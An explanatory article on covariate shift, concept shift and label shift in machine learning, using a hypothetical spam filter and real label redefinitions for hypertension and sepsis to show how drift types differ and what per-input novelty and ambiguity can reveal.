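# Covariate Shift and Concept Shift: Changed Inputs, Changed Meanings, and What Drift Detectors Can Tell Apart

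## Covariate shift, concept shift and label shift

A classifier is a rule that assigns a label to an input, such as "spam" or "not spam" to a message. In supervised learning, an algorithm fits this rule to labeled training examples. The standard theory assumes that the inputs and labels in later use come from the same probability distribution as those examples, but often they don't. This mismatch is called *dataset shift*, or usually *drift* when it is tracked over time.

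Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes, but any given input still has the same chance of each label. (Covariates are input variables.) Under concept shift, those chances change, as when a kind of message that used to be mostly spam is now mostly legitimate. Someone who watches incoming mail can notice a new mix of messages, but may see no sign that a familiar kind of message now has a different label. The online textbook Dive into Deep Learning gives an extreme example in *Environment and Distribution Shift*, where all cats become "dogs" and all dogs become "cats" while the pictures stay the same, so nobody could detect the change from the pictures alone.

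### The joint distribution and its two factorisations

X is the input and Y is the label. The joint distribution P(X, Y) gives the probability of every pair of input and label. For example, a hypothetical mail filter is trained on messages that are half plain and half payment requests. Spam makes up 10% of the plain messages and 80% of the payment requests. A third kind of message, which contains a QR code, is absent from the training data.

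| Share of training mail | Spam | Not spam | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain messages | 5% | 45% | 50% |
| Payment requests | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| QR-code messages | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Total | 45% | 55% | 100% |

Along the rows, the table splits into how common each kind of message is, P(X), and the chance that a message of that kind is spam, P(Y|X), the probability of Y given X:

P(X, Y) = P(Y|X) P(X)

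The 40% for spam payment requests is 0.8 × 0.5. P(Y|X) is the input-label relation, and it is what a classifier tries to capture. Down the columns, the same table splits into the overall share of spam, P(Y), and the make-up of spam and of legitimate mail, P(X|Y):

P(X, Y) = P(X|Y) P(Y)

Now the 40% is 8/9 × 0.45, because payment requests make up eight ninths of the spam. They make up only two elevenths of the legitimate mail.

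The filter marks payment requests as spam and lets plain messages through. If both kinds of mistake count equally, no other rule for these two kinds of message makes fewer mistakes. The training data don't indicate how to classify QR-code messages.

### The definitions

With P_train for the distribution in training and P_use for the distribution in use, the definitions are:

- Dataset shift: P_train(X, Y) ≠ P_use(X, Y).
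- Covariate shift: P_train(X) ≠ P_use(X), while P_train(Y|X) = P_use(Y|X).
- Concept shift: P_train(Y|X) ≠ P_use(Y|X). It is *pure* if P_train(X) = P_use(X).
- Label shift: P_train(Y) ≠ P_use(Y), while P_train(X|Y) = P_use(X|Y).

The joint distribution is the product of P(Y|X) and P(X), so it cannot change unless at least one of them does. Every dataset shift is therefore a covariate shift, a pure concept shift, or a mixture in which both factors change. Label shift does not add a further compartment. It describes a change by way of the other factorisation, and it usually lands among the mixtures. Bayes' rule shows why. For a message of kind x,

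P(spam|x) / P(not spam|x) = [P(x|spam) / P(x|not spam)] × [P(spam) / P(not spam)]

Label shift changes the overall odds of spam but leaves P(x|spam) and P(x|not spam) the same. The odds that a given message is spam change by the same factor as the overall odds, so P(Y|X) changes too. The exception is an input whose label was already certain, because the odds of the other label are zero and stay zero. Dive into Deep Learning points out that label shift and covariate shift can both hold at once when the input fully determines the label.

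The definitions have a gap because P_train(Y|X) is defined only for inputs in the *support* of the training distribution, that is, inputs the distribution can produce. A QR-code message is outside the support, so there is no training value to compare with the later one.

### Where the terms came from

Concept drift is the older term. Schlimmer and Granger (1986) listed it among their key words in *Incremental Learning from Noisy Data*, where they studied how to learn a concept from unreliable examples when the concept itself may change. In *Beyond Incremental Processing* (1986), they described the difficulty of telling whether a failed prediction is due to noise or the concept is beginning to drift. Their program STAGGER learned logical descriptions of a category and tracked them as they changed.

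In *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts* (*Machine Learning*, 1996), Gerhard Widmer and Miroslav Kubat traced the changes to a hidden context. "Mild weather", for example, means one thing in Siberia and another in Central Africa. Another of their cases was a program that distributed work among computers. Whether a computer counted as overloaded depended on the kind of work it was doing, but the program had data only on queue lengths. Their FLORA programs relied on a window of recent examples and shortened it when accuracy fell. They could do this only because they received the correct answer after each guess.

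The statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira introduced the term "covariate shift" in 2000 for the case where the training inputs have a different density from the inputs on which the predictions will be evaluated. He proposed weighting each training example by the ratio of the evaluation density to the training density, so that examples count for more where inputs are more common in evaluation than in training.

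In 2009, Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues collected work on the subject in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*. Amos Storkey's opening chapter sorts shifts by the process that produces the data, and argues that covariate shift needs no correction if the model has P(Y|X) right. For example, suppose a model predicts lung cancer from smoking habits, and a public smoking ban then changes how many people smoke. The risk for a person with given habits stays the same, so a model that predicted it correctly before the ban still does. Storkey grants that weighting helps when the model is too simple, such as when it fits a straight line to a curve and the later inputs all fall on one stretch of the curve. He sees this as a way to reduce computation, since a richer model would have fitted the whole curve. The argument is sound, but barring luck, a model can have P(Y|X) right only where it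 had data.

### The attempt to unify the names

By 2012 writers were using the same name for different kinds of shift, and some kinds had several names. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) compared the competing definitions. Most authors who defined covariate shift carefully held P(Y|X) fixed, but Cieslak and Chawla had defined it as a change in P(Y|X).

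Moreno-Torres and colleagues proposed four definitions. They first divided problems by causal direction. In X→Y problems, the inputs cause the label. Their example is card fraud, where the user's behaviour determines whether there is fraud. In Y→X problems, the label causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms.

1. Dataset shift is any difference between the joint distributions in training and test.
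2. Covariate shift occurs only in X→Y problems. P(X) changes and P(Y|X) does not.
3. Prior probability shift, their name for label shift, occurs only in Y→X problems. P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) does not.
4. Concept shift, in X→Y problems, is a change in P(Y|X) with P(X) unchanged. In Y→X problems it is a change in P(X|Y) with P(Y) unchanged.

That leaves the cases where both factors change. The paper mentions them for completeness, as rarer and, at the time, impossible to solve.

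In a one-dimensional example of the scheme, the training inputs cluster around −2 and 2, and the probability of a positive label rises steeply as the input passes zero. Under covariate shift, the clusters move to −1 and 1, but the probability of a positive label for any given input is unchanged. Under concept shift, the clusters stay where they were, but now only inputs in a band around zero tend to be positive.

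The scheme is tidy but has drawbacks. Taken strictly, it implies that the same mail filter could never suffer both covariate shift and prior probability shift, because its problem has only one causal direction. Dive into Deep Learning treats causal direction as a guide to which assumption is plausible, which seems a better use of it. The scheme also gives "concept shift" two meanings. In an epidemic, for example, the disease produces the same cough as before, but a cough is now much stronger evidence of the disease. Moreno-Torres and colleagues would call this prior probability shift and not concept shift, even though P(Y|X), the quantity a diagnostic classifier estimates, has changed.

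From here on, concept shift means a change in P(Y|X), regardless of the causal direction between X and Y and whether or not P(X) also changes. Under this definition, label shift usually counts as concept shift too, even when the label's meaning hasn't changed.

Even the unifying paper mixes up the terms in two places. Its closing summary describes prior probability shift as a change in P(Y) with P(Y|X) fixed, which would make it a kind of covariate shift. One of its examples also shows covariate shift moving the best boundary between two classes. The inputs form two bell curves, one for each class, centred on −1.5 and 1.5, and the right-hand curve moves to 0.5. If the labels move with the curves, P(Y|X) has changed, so this is not pure covariate shift. If P(Y|X) stays fixed, the best label for every input stays the same, and so does the best boundary. The best fit available to an overly simple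 model can still change, as in Storkey's straight-line example.

### Rival names

The drift literature kept its own vocabulary, and Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues (2013) give the fullest account of it in *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation*. Their running example is a reader who wants property news while looking for a flat. If the news site changes its editor, the writing style changes but the same articles remain relevant, which they call population drift. Once the reader has bought a home and starts planning a holiday, articles on holiday homes become relevant and those on dwelling houses stop being relevant. This is real concept drift, a change in P(Y|X), and it can happen whether or not the articles themselves change.

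The term "virtual drift", the counterpart of "real drift", has changed meaning. Both terms go back to Widmer and Kubat's *Effective Learning in Dynamic Environments by Explicit Context Tracking* (1993). For them, real drift was a change in the world, such as a change in what people call modern music. Virtual drift happened only in the computer's model of the world, because the examples arrived in a skewed order or the model lacked a relevant feature. A skewed order changes P(X). But when a missing feature changes, the relation between the visible inputs and the label can change too, so some of what they called virtual drift is concept shift by the definition above. In the simpler current usage, virtual drift affects P(X) and real drift affects P(Y|X), as in Oliveira, Minku and Oliveira's *Tackling virtual and real concept drifts* (2021).

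"Population drift" has been used in conflicting ways. Moreno-Torres and colleagues list it as an equivalent of covariate shift. But Kelly and colleagues, to whom the survey by Gama and colleagues traces the term, used it for changes in the class frequencies or in P(Y|X), according to *A Framework for Generating Data to Simulate Changing Environments*. That paper also tries to avoid the term "concept drift" because it is so confusing, and with good reason. In *Learning under Concept Drift*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020) knew the 2012 scheme but still called any change in the joint distribution concept drift, because more and more publications did so.

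| Name | What changes | Equivalent term |
|---|---|---|
| Real drift | The input-label relation | Concept shift |
| Virtual drift, as Oliveira and colleagues use it | The input distribution | Covariate shift, if the relation stays fixed |
| Virtual drift, as Widmer and Kubat used it | The learner's model, while the world stays the same | None |
| Population drift | Depends on the author: the inputs, the class frequencies or the input-label relation | None |
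| Concept drift, as Lu and colleagues use it | Anything in the joint distribution | Dataset shift |
| Prior probability shift | The label frequencies | Label shift |
| Posterior drift | The input-label relation ("posterior" is the Bayesian name for the probability of a label given the input) | Concept shift |

Concept shift is also different from "semantic shift", a term from out-of-distribution detection, the field that tries to flag inputs unlike the training data. Semantic shift means that inputs from new classes appear, such as a horse shown to a classifier of cats and dogs. If people started calling cats dogs, P(Y|X) would change for every cat picture, but there would be no semantic shift because no new class would have appeared.

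### Five deployments of the mail filter

Suppose the filter, trained on the mail in the first table, goes to work in five different places.

1. Payment requests rise to 80% of mail and plain messages fall to 20%. Within each kind, the share of spam is what it was in training. This is covariate shift.
2. QR-code messages make up 40% of mail, and plain messages and payment requests 30% each. This is covariate shift with inputs from outside the training support.
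3. The proportions of the kinds stay as in training, but only 30% of payment requests are spam. This is pure concept shift.
4. Spam falls from 45% to 20% of mail, while P(X|Y) stays fixed: payment requests are still eight ninths of the spam and two elevenths of the legitimate mail. This is label shift.
5. The proportions of the kinds stay as in training, but spam rises to 20% of plain messages and 90% of payment requests. This is pure concept shift again.

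Deployments 1 and 4 are easy to confuse because in both, the mix of messages and the overall share of spam change together. But a payment request is as likely to be spam as before in deployment 1, and less likely in deployment 4, even though spammers in deployment 4 write the same kinds of messages as before. Deployment 4 is therefore also a concept shift, though not a pure one.

Calling deployment 2 covariate shift assumes that QR-code messages already had a definite probability of being spam and that the training set merely lacked examples of them. No training data could check this assumption. Without its QR-code messages, the mail in deployment 2 is half plain and half payment requests, exactly the training mix. The training set could therefore be a sample of this mail from which some fixed procedure had removed every QR-code message, which Moreno-Torres and colleagues call censorship.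 Shimodaira's weights can't correct for this, because the density ratio for a QR-code message is 0.4 divided by zero and there is no training example to weight.

Gama and colleagues illustrate real drift as a change that moves the decision boundary and makes the old model obsolete. Deployment 5 does not fit that illustration. The input-label relation has changed for every message the filter receives, but the best rule is still to mark payment requests as spam and let plain messages through.

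## What a change in the input-label relation can mean

P(Y|X) is how often each label goes with each input, and it can change because someone redefined the label, because a fact that the model has no record of has changed, or because the label has become more or less common overall. Only the first changes what the label means, but several authors have defined concept shift as a change in meaning, as the word "concept" suggests. Among the definitions that Moreno-Torres and colleagues collected, one reads "changes to the definitions of the classes". Another comes from a paper that used the name "class definition change" for any change in P(Y|X) with P(X) unaltered.

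All three could happen to the mail filter. Its operator might decide that unsolicited invoices from real companies no longer count as spam, which is a redefinition because it changes the rule people use to assign the label. The rule might stay the same while more of the filter's users come to have suppliers who bill by email, so that more payment requests are genuine. Or there might be less spam, as in deployment 4, where the chance that a payment request is spam falls from 80% to 55%.

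### Redefinitions of hypertension and sepsis

In 2017 the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association lowered the blood pressure cutoff for hypertension in adults from 140/90 mmHg to 130/80 (Al Kibria, 2019, *Racial/ethnic disparities in prevalence, treatment, and control of hypertension among US adults*). Reaching either the first number (systolic pressure) or the second (diastolic pressure) is enough for the diagnosis.

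Consider a hypothetical classifier that predicts the diagnosis from the reading alone. When the guideline took effect, the probability of the label "hypertension" went from 0 to 1 for a reading of 135/85, but stayed at 0 for 115/75 and at 1 for 150/95. Nobody's blood pressure changed that day, so P(X) stayed the same and this is a pure concept shift, confined to a band of readings. *Projected Impact of Nonpharmacologic Management of Stage 1 Hypertension* puts the number of US adults whom the guideline newly placed in the lowest stage of hypertension at 31 million. In a national health survey from 2011 to 2014, the same measurements put 31.9% of adults in the hypertension category by the older criteria and 45.6% by the new ones. According to the American College of Cardiology's *New High Blood Pressure Guideline Emphasizes Prevention, Early Treatment* (2025), the criteria have not changed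 since.

The size of the shift depends on which label the model predicts. The 2017 guideline recommended drugs for only a small part of the newly diagnosed group, mainly older people and those with other risk factors. In the same survey, the share of adults who qualified for drugs rose only from 34.3% to 36.2%. The shift would have been much smaller for a model that predicted who qualified for drugs than for one that predicted the diagnosis.

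Better figures on how a redefinition affects a working model come from research on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. American hospitals use several definitions of it at the same time. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) evaluated a widely sold model that scores every adult patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. They had trained it on about 250,000 earlier hospital encounters, labeled by a definition called Sepsis-3. They then ran it for several months in 2024 without showing clinicians the scores, and labeled the same 198,494 encounters separately by Sepsis-3, by SEP-1, which hospitals use for quality reporting, and by the Adult Sepsis Event definition, which is used for public health surveillance.

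| Definition | Encounters with sepsis | Share of all encounters | Ranking score (AUROC) | Average precision (AUPRC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3, used in training | 5,832 | 2.9% | 0.89 | 0.24 |
| SEP-1 | 2,366 | 1.2% | 0.94 | 0.16 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 3,881 | 2.0% | 0.85 | 0.11 |

The ranking score is the chance that the model scored a random encounter with sepsis higher than a random one without it. Precision is the share of flagged encounters with sepsis, and the last column averages it over different cutoffs. The model ranked patients better under SEP-1 than under the definition it had learned from, so changing the definition doesn't necessarily make every measure worse.

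Switching the definition from Sepsis-3 to SEP-1, however, would have at least halved the number of correct alarms, with the same patients and the same model. At a cutoff of 9, which gave the best balance for Sepsis-3, the model flagged 21.2% of encounters, or about 42,000, and 11.4% of those met the Sepsis-3 definition. There were only 2,366 SEP-1 cases in all, so at most 5.6% of the flagged encounters could have met that definition.

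The comparison is imperfect because each definition also sets its own time of onset, and only scores before that time count. No hospital in the study switched definitions, but a switch is plausible because a revised version of the Adult Sepsis Event definition is already under consideration.

Ianatchkova (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework for Annotation Shift in Cross-Domain Machine Learning*, calls this kind of change annotation shift, defined as a change in the distribution of assigned labels given the underlying state, such as the patient's actual blood pressure. The term also covers unofficial changes, for example when two hospitals enter different diagnosis codes for the same test result. Ianatchkova warns that changes in how common a condition is, or in how the data are acquired, can produce similar patterns in the data.

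### Hidden context

Widmer and Kubat's "hidden context" covers both changed meanings and changed facts. In one of their examples, Beatles fans and the Depeche Mode generation had different ideas of a fashionable haircut, so the same haircut got a different label because the standard had changed. In another, rules for predicting the weather may vary with the season. Rain means the same thing in July as in January, but how often a given sky or pressure reading comes before rain differs, and a program without access to the date can't allow for this.

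For an unrecorded fact u, the input-label relation is an average over the values u can take:

P(Y|x) = Σ_u P(Y|x, u) P(u|x)

The first factor is the probability of the label given both the input and the fact. The second is how common each value of the fact is among cases with input x. A change in either factor can change P(Y|x).

In deployment 3, u is whether the recipient's supplier bills by email. If the supplier doesn't, a payment request is spam 90% of the time. If it does, a payment request is spam 10% of the time. In training, 12.5% of payment requests went to people whose supplier bills by email, so the overall chance of spam was

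0.9 × 0.875 + 0.1 × 0.125 = 0.80

Then more suppliers start to bill by email, and that share rises to 75%:

0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.30

The 90% and 10% figures are the same before and after. Only the mix of recipients has changed, and the filter has no access to it.

Redefining spam could produce the same figures. Suppose the operator stops counting unsolicited invoices from real companies as spam, and these had made up five eighths of the spam among payment requests. The spam rate would then also fall from 80% to 30%. The operator couldn't distinguish the two cases from the kinds of message and their labels, however much data it had, because the joint distribution of X and Y is the same in both. But it could ask its current labelers to relabel the old training messages. They would label many of them differently after a redefinition, but would give the same labels again if only the suppliers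 had changed.

### The same event as a covariate shift

Now suppose the operator adds the supplier's billing method to the filter's inputs. There are then two kinds of payment request:

| Recipient's supplier | Share of all mail in training | Share of all mail in deployment 3 | Chance of spam, both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not bill by email | 43.75% | 12.5% | 90% |
| Bills by email | 6.25% | 37.5% | 10% |

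The second kind has become six times as common, but each kind is as likely to be spam as it was before. Deployment 3 is therefore a covariate shift if the billing method is among the model's inputs, and a pure concept shift if it is not. The suppliers did the same thing in both cases, so whether an event counts as a covariate shift or a concept shift depends on which variables the model receives.

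A medical example in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations via Human Annotations* (2020) has the same structure. A model learns from the general population to predict heart disease from features such as obesity, and is then tested on recent smokers in a rehabilitation center. The relation between obesity and heart disease is different there, so this is a concept shift. If smoking is the only unmeasured variable that differs, recording it restores a fixed relation. Some assumption of this kind is needed because, according to the paper, a method that guarded against every possible change in the relation could make no predictions.

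According to Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023) in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, there is no real drift if the label is independent of time for any given input. In deployment 3, the date of a payment request does help predict whether it is spam, since later requests are more often genuine. But among requests to recipients with the same billing arrangement, the date doesn't help, because it was only a stand-in for that missing variable.

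A change in how inputs are recorded can cause a concept shift, as a theorem in *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims* (2023) shows. Let U be an unobserved variable, such as a patient's actual condition, and let X and X' be two different records of it. Suppose that P(U), P(Y|U) and the way X' records U all stay fixed, but the way X records U changes, perhaps because a hospital has adopted new billing codes. Then P(Y|X') stays the same, but P(Y|X) may change. The reason is again that P(Y|x') is an average of P(Y|u), with weights P(u|x'). By Bayes' rule, those weights depend only on P(x'|u) and P(U), which haven't changed. The weights for X can change because P(x|u) has. The new billing codes may therefore produce a concept shift for a model that uses them, even though the patients and the meaning of the label are the same.

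Formally, one can turn any concept shift into a covariate shift by recording enough. This is true even of a redefinition, since one could make the version of the labeling rule an input, and P(Y|X) would stay fixed for each version. But the new version would lie outside the support of the training data, so the model would have learned nothing about it. Recording the billing method helps because one in eight payment requests in training already went to someone whose supplier bills by email, so the filter had examples from which to learn the 10%.

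Sometimes the fact can't be recorded because the text doesn't contain it. For example, a message does not usually mention how the recipient's other bills arrive. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) deals with variables that language models can't capture from text, and argues that established methods address only the shifts that the text reveals. Its method estimates how much influence a missing variable could plausibly have, without recovering the variable itself, and then calculates the model's worst possible performance within that range. Training can also aim to improve this worst case.

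### Causal and anticausal problems

Knowing how the data were generated may help predict which kind of shift to expect when the data alone don't settle it. In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) call P(E|C) the mechanism that turns a cause C into an effect E. They assume that this mechanism is independent of P(C), meaning that neither contains information about the other. A change in the mechanism is then no reason to believe that the distribution of causes has also changed, and vice versa. This independence usually fails for P(E) and P(C|E), because both depend on the mechanism and on P(C). A change in either the mechanism or P(C) is therefore likely to affect both P(E) and P(C|E).

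In their terms, an X→Y problem is causal, because the model predicts an effect from its cause. Their example is predicting from a DNA sequence how a cell will splice the gene, meaning which pieces it will cut out and which it will join. The sequences differ between species, but the basic splicing machinery may have changed little during evolution. P(Y|X) represents this mechanism, so a change in the inputs gives no reason to expect a change in the relation, and covariate shift is the natural assumption.

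A Y→X problem is anticausal, because the model predicts a cause from its effect. For example, someone intends to write a 7, that intention produces an image, and a classifier must recover the digit from the image. Here the mechanism is P(X|Y), which describes how people draw each digit. P(Y|X) changes whenever some digits become more common, so label shift is the natural assumption.

The causal direction also affects what one can learn without labels. In an anticausal problem, P(X) and P(Y|X) both depend on P(Y), so a change in the inputs can be evidence of a change in the relation. In a causal problem, it is not evidence of such a change under the independence assumption. Schölkopf and colleagues concluded that unlabeled examples should help a model learn P(Y|X) in anticausal problems but not in causal ones, and results from three earlier studies supported this. In *Causality for Machine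 Learning* (2019), Schölkopf recalled that the group started from the intuition that classifiers built on causal mechanisms should be robust, then noticed that many classifiers in practice seemed to work on anticausal problems.

*Causality matters in medical imaging* offers a simple test of causal direction. If editing the image beforehand could have changed the annotation, the image causes the annotation. A doctor's outline of a tumor on a scan meets this condition. A lab result from the tissue doesn't, because changing the pixels wouldn't alter it. For the mail filter, the direction depends on where the labels come from. If staff read each message and decide whether it is spam, editing the message could change the label, so the problem is causal. If the label comes from a later fraud investigation into the sender, editing the archived copy wouldn't change the label, so the problem looks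 anticausal.

The argument for stability is therefore weaker when people can redefine the labels. Schölkopf and colleagues find independence plausible for "a mechanism of nature that does not care what we feed into it". When staff read and label messages, the mechanism is an office policy, which people can rewrite at any time. They may well do so because new kinds of message have started to arrive, and then the inputs and the input-label relation change together.

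Hidden context is another difficulty. Their analysis assumes that no unobserved variable influences both cause and effect, but a supplier's billing method affects both how many payment requests a person gets and how many of them are genuine. Even without such a common cause, all other influences on the effect go into a noise term, and they note that this noise may differ between datasets while the function linking cause and effect stays the same. P(Y|X) would then change even though the causal rule had not. According to *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (2020), a changed conditional distribution can be read as a change in the process that generates a variable only if one conditions on the variables relevant to that process, and the dataset often lacks some of them.

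### Redefinition without concept shift

Changes in suppliers, in billing codes and in the amount of spam can all alter P(Y|X) without a redefinition. A redefinition can also leave P(X, Y) unchanged. At a clinic for young athletes whose readings were always below 130/80, the 2017 guideline would have changed the meaning of "hypertension" as much as anywhere else, but it would have changed no patient's label, so P(X, Y) would have stayed the same. If the mail filter's operator ruled that every message with a QR code counts as spam, this would alter no distribution until such a message arrived.

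A redefinition can leave P(Y|X) unchanged even when it changes labels. Suppose the operator stops counting invoices from real companies as spam but starts counting unsolicited appeals from charities, and the two are equally common among payment requests. The chance that a payment request is spam is still 80%. Many individual messages now have the opposite label, but the change doesn't show at the level of detail at which the filter sorts mail.

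### When the cause matters

Even someone who only needs correct predictions has reason to care about the cause of the change when repairing the model with less than a full set of new labels. The cause doesn't seem to matter for noticing the problem. In deployment 3 the filter's error rate rises from 15% to 40%, and it would do so whether the suppliers or the policy had changed. An alarm would be equally useful in both cases, and with enough newly labeled messages the operator could retrain the filter either way.

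After a redefinition, the old inputs are still valid but some of the old labels are wrong. The easiest repair is often to relabel the old data under the new rule, if the records contain the information that rule requires. For hypertension, this mostly means comparing stored blood pressure readings with a new threshold. Old scores also need recalculating, because precision measured under one definition of sepsis can't be assumed to hold under another.

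If an unrecorded fact has changed, the old labels are still right, and relabeling would waste effort. Recording the fact may help more than retraining. With the billing method as an input, the filter would mark a payment request as spam only if the recipient's supplier doesn't bill by email, and it would make mistakes on 10% of mail in both training and deployment 3. Without that input, the best rule for deployment 3 is to let everything through, which is wrong for 20% of mail, and the operator would have to revise the rule whenever the suppliers changed again.

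*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) recommends this kind of repair based on a constructed example. A model trained on West Virginia data that left out education did worse in Maryland, where education levels differ, and the paper's method attributed a substantial part of the loss to a changed P(Y|X). An analyst who suspected education could add that variable to the original training set. This often costs less than collecting enough Maryland data to fit a new model, and it makes the model more accurate overall. However, the method does not identify the missing variable, so the analyst has to know the subject well enough to guess it.

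When a hidden context recurs, as the seasons do, a program can also reuse what it learned before. One of Widmer and Kubat's programs stored its old descriptions of a concept and tried them again when it detected a possible change of context. This would be a poor response to the 2017 guideline, since nobody expects the old cutoff to return. If only the base rate has changed, the operator can adjust the filter's probabilities without relearning the relation.

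The causes also differ in how an operator might learn of them. Medical societies publish their new criteria, and a company that rewrites its spam policy has to tell the people who apply it, so a model's operator can read about the redefinition, possibly before it takes effect. The operator of a mail filter gets no such notice when suppliers start billing their customers by email.

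## Novelty and ambiguity compared with the two shifts

An operator who has no notice of a change might hope for a warning from the messages themselves. A message is *novel* if the training mail contained little or nothing like it. It is *ambiguous* if rules that fit the training mail about equally well give it different labels. Novelty and ambiguity are properties of a single input, given the training data, whereas a shift is a difference between two distributions. It is therefore wrong to treat novelty as covariate shift seen in one message, or ambiguity as concept shift seen in one message.

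### Two properties of a single input

An input x is novel if P_train(x) is zero or falls below a chosen threshold. For continuous inputs such as images, P_train(x) is a probability density. Whether an input is novel depends on how one represents it, since a scanned invoice may be rare as a grid of pixels but common as a list of words.

Ambiguity depends on a set of candidate rules, H, and a tolerance, ε. The rules that fit well enough are

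R(ε) = {h in H : h has a training error of at most ε}

and x is ambiguous, or disputed, if two rules in R(ε) label it differently. If they all give it the same label, the label is agreed.

The mail filter distinguishes three kinds of message, so there are eight possible rules. Marking payment requests as spam and letting plain messages through gives an error of 15% on the training mail. Letting both through gives 45%, marking both gives 55%, and marking only the plain messages gives 85%. How a rule treats QR-code messages doesn't affect these figures. At a tolerance of 20%, two rules remain, which differ only on QR-code messages. Any tolerance from 15% to just under 45% gives the same result. At 50%, letting everything through would also count as a good fit, so the remaining rules would disagree about payment requests too.

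Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, describe the case of zero tolerance, where R(ε) has the older name "version space". This case assumes that some rule gets every training label right, which no rule for the mail filter does. One of their illustrations shows that H affects whether the rules that fit the training examples give a new point the same label. The rules are rectangles, and a point is positive if it lies inside. If the sides must run parallel to the axes, all the rectangles that fit the examples give the same label to two of three new points. If tilted rectangles are also allowed, each of the three points gets conflicting labels from rectangles that fit the same examples.

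### Ambiguity and noise

Payment requests are not ambiguous, because both remaining rules mark them as spam. The filter is still wrong about one in five, and both rules would make these mistakes even if the operator knew P(Y|X) exactly. This is noise, or aleatoric uncertainty, whereas uncertainty due to a lack of knowledge is epistemic. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means "head" or "tail". Someone may be equally unsure about both, but a dictionary can only help with the word. Labels for QR-code messages would likewise supply knowledge the filter lacks, while more labels for payment requests would only make the 80% estimate more precise.

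The word "ambiguity" can be confusing here because some authors use it to mean noise. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026), for example, associates aleatoric uncertainty with ambiguity in the data.

The standard way to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty is to take several models that output probabilities and measure the entropy of their predictions, which is how unpredictable the outcome is. Suppose one model gives a QR-code message a 10% chance of being spam and another gives it 90%. Their average, 50%, has an entropy of 1 bit. Each individual prediction has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, which is the aleatoric part. The remaining 0.53 bits are the epistemic part. If both models had predicted 50%, the whole bit would have been aleatoric.

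These estimates don't always work well. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) cites a finding by Tomov and colleagues that existing estimators do little better than chance when the labels contain non-trivial noise. The epistemic part can also shrink as models get larger, even if the gaps in the training data remain, according to work cited in *Structural Limits*. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) reports that its own design separates the two parts more cleanly. The epistemic part tracked the model's errors and the aleatoric part tracked disagreement between human annotators, but only in datasets that recorded such disagreement.

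The boundary between noise and ambiguity also depends on the choice of inputs. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that adding a feature tends to reduce aleatoric uncertainty and increase epistemic uncertainty, because the richer model is harder to fit. This happens to the mail filter if the operator adds the supplier's billing method as an input. The best rule then has a training error of only 10%, but the old rule, which marks every payment request, still has an error of 15%, within the 20% tolerance. The two rules disagree about payment requests to people whose suppliers bill by email, which make up 6.25% of the training mail. Without the billing method, the filter could not tell these messages from other payment requests, and there was no disagreement about them.

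### Familiar or novel, agreed or disputed

Novelty and ambiguity can occur together or separately, so there are four combinations:

| | Agreed | Disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | A payment request, if the filter has no billing method | A payment request to someone whose supplier bills by email, if the filter has the billing method |
| Novel | A blood pressure of 230/135, if the training readings stop at 200/120 | A QR-code message |

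The blood pressure reading is novel, but every rule of the form "hypertension above some cutoff" that fits the training readings gives it the same label. These rules agree because H is restricted to cutoffs. If H contained every possible rule, the rules that fit would always disagree about an input with zero training probability, because reversing a rule's label for that input would not change its training error. Agreement about a novel input is therefore only as reliable as the assumptions used to narrow down H.

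The training data limit how much two rules can disagree on familiar inputs. If one rule labels a message "spam" and the other labels it "not spam", one of them must be wrong. Two rules that each mislabel at most ε of the training mail can therefore disagree on at most 2ε of it. If ε is 20%, they can disagree on at most 40%, so they cannot disagree on every message of a kind that makes up half the training mail. This limit does not apply to later mail, since senders can send the disputed messages in any proportion.

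*Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) makes a related distinction within epistemic uncertainty. It separates doubt about whether the model is still working in the domain where its training data are informative from variation due to a finite dataset or imperfect training.

### Why the two equations fail

The five deployments of the mail filter show that the properties of single messages have little to do with the kind of shift. The filter here does not have the billing method, and the tolerance is 20%.

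| Deployment | Kind of shift | Novel messages | Disputed messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Covariate shift | None | None |
| 2 | Covariate shift outside the training support | 40% of mail | 40% of mail |
| 3 | Pure concept shift | None | None |
| 4 | Label shift | None | None |
| 5 | Pure concept shift | None | None |

Each message in deployment 1 is of a kind that made up half the training mail. A detector that checked messages one at a time for novelty would find nothing, however long it ran, because the change is visible only in the proportions of each kind.

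Novel inputs can also appear without a covariate shift. Suppose a kind of message counts as novel if it makes up less than one in 10,000 messages. If one kind has always made up one in 20,000, a filter that handles a million messages a day will receive about 50 of them daily on average, even though P(X) is the same as in training. Novelty guarantees a covariate shift only when inputs that had no chance of occurring in training can now occur.

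Deployment 3 is a counterexample to the other equation. Payment requests are spam much less often than in training, but they are familiar and both rules in R(ε) mark them as spam. A better threshold or tolerance would not help, because novelty and ambiguity depend on the input, the training data and H. None of these has changed, so a payment request gets the same scores before and after the shift. Similarly, the 2017 guideline on hypertension changed the diagnosis for a reading of 135/85 but would not have changed its scores. A classifier trained on earlier diagnoses could have had thousands of such readings, all labeled as not hypertensive, and every rule that fitted them would have given the same label.

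Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the general point with a coin. From a series of tosses, one can estimate the coin's bias and how uncertain that estimate is, but this uncertainty doesn't cover the possibility that someone replaces the coin. They conclude that if sudden changes are possible, assessing uncertainty becomes difficult, if not impossible.

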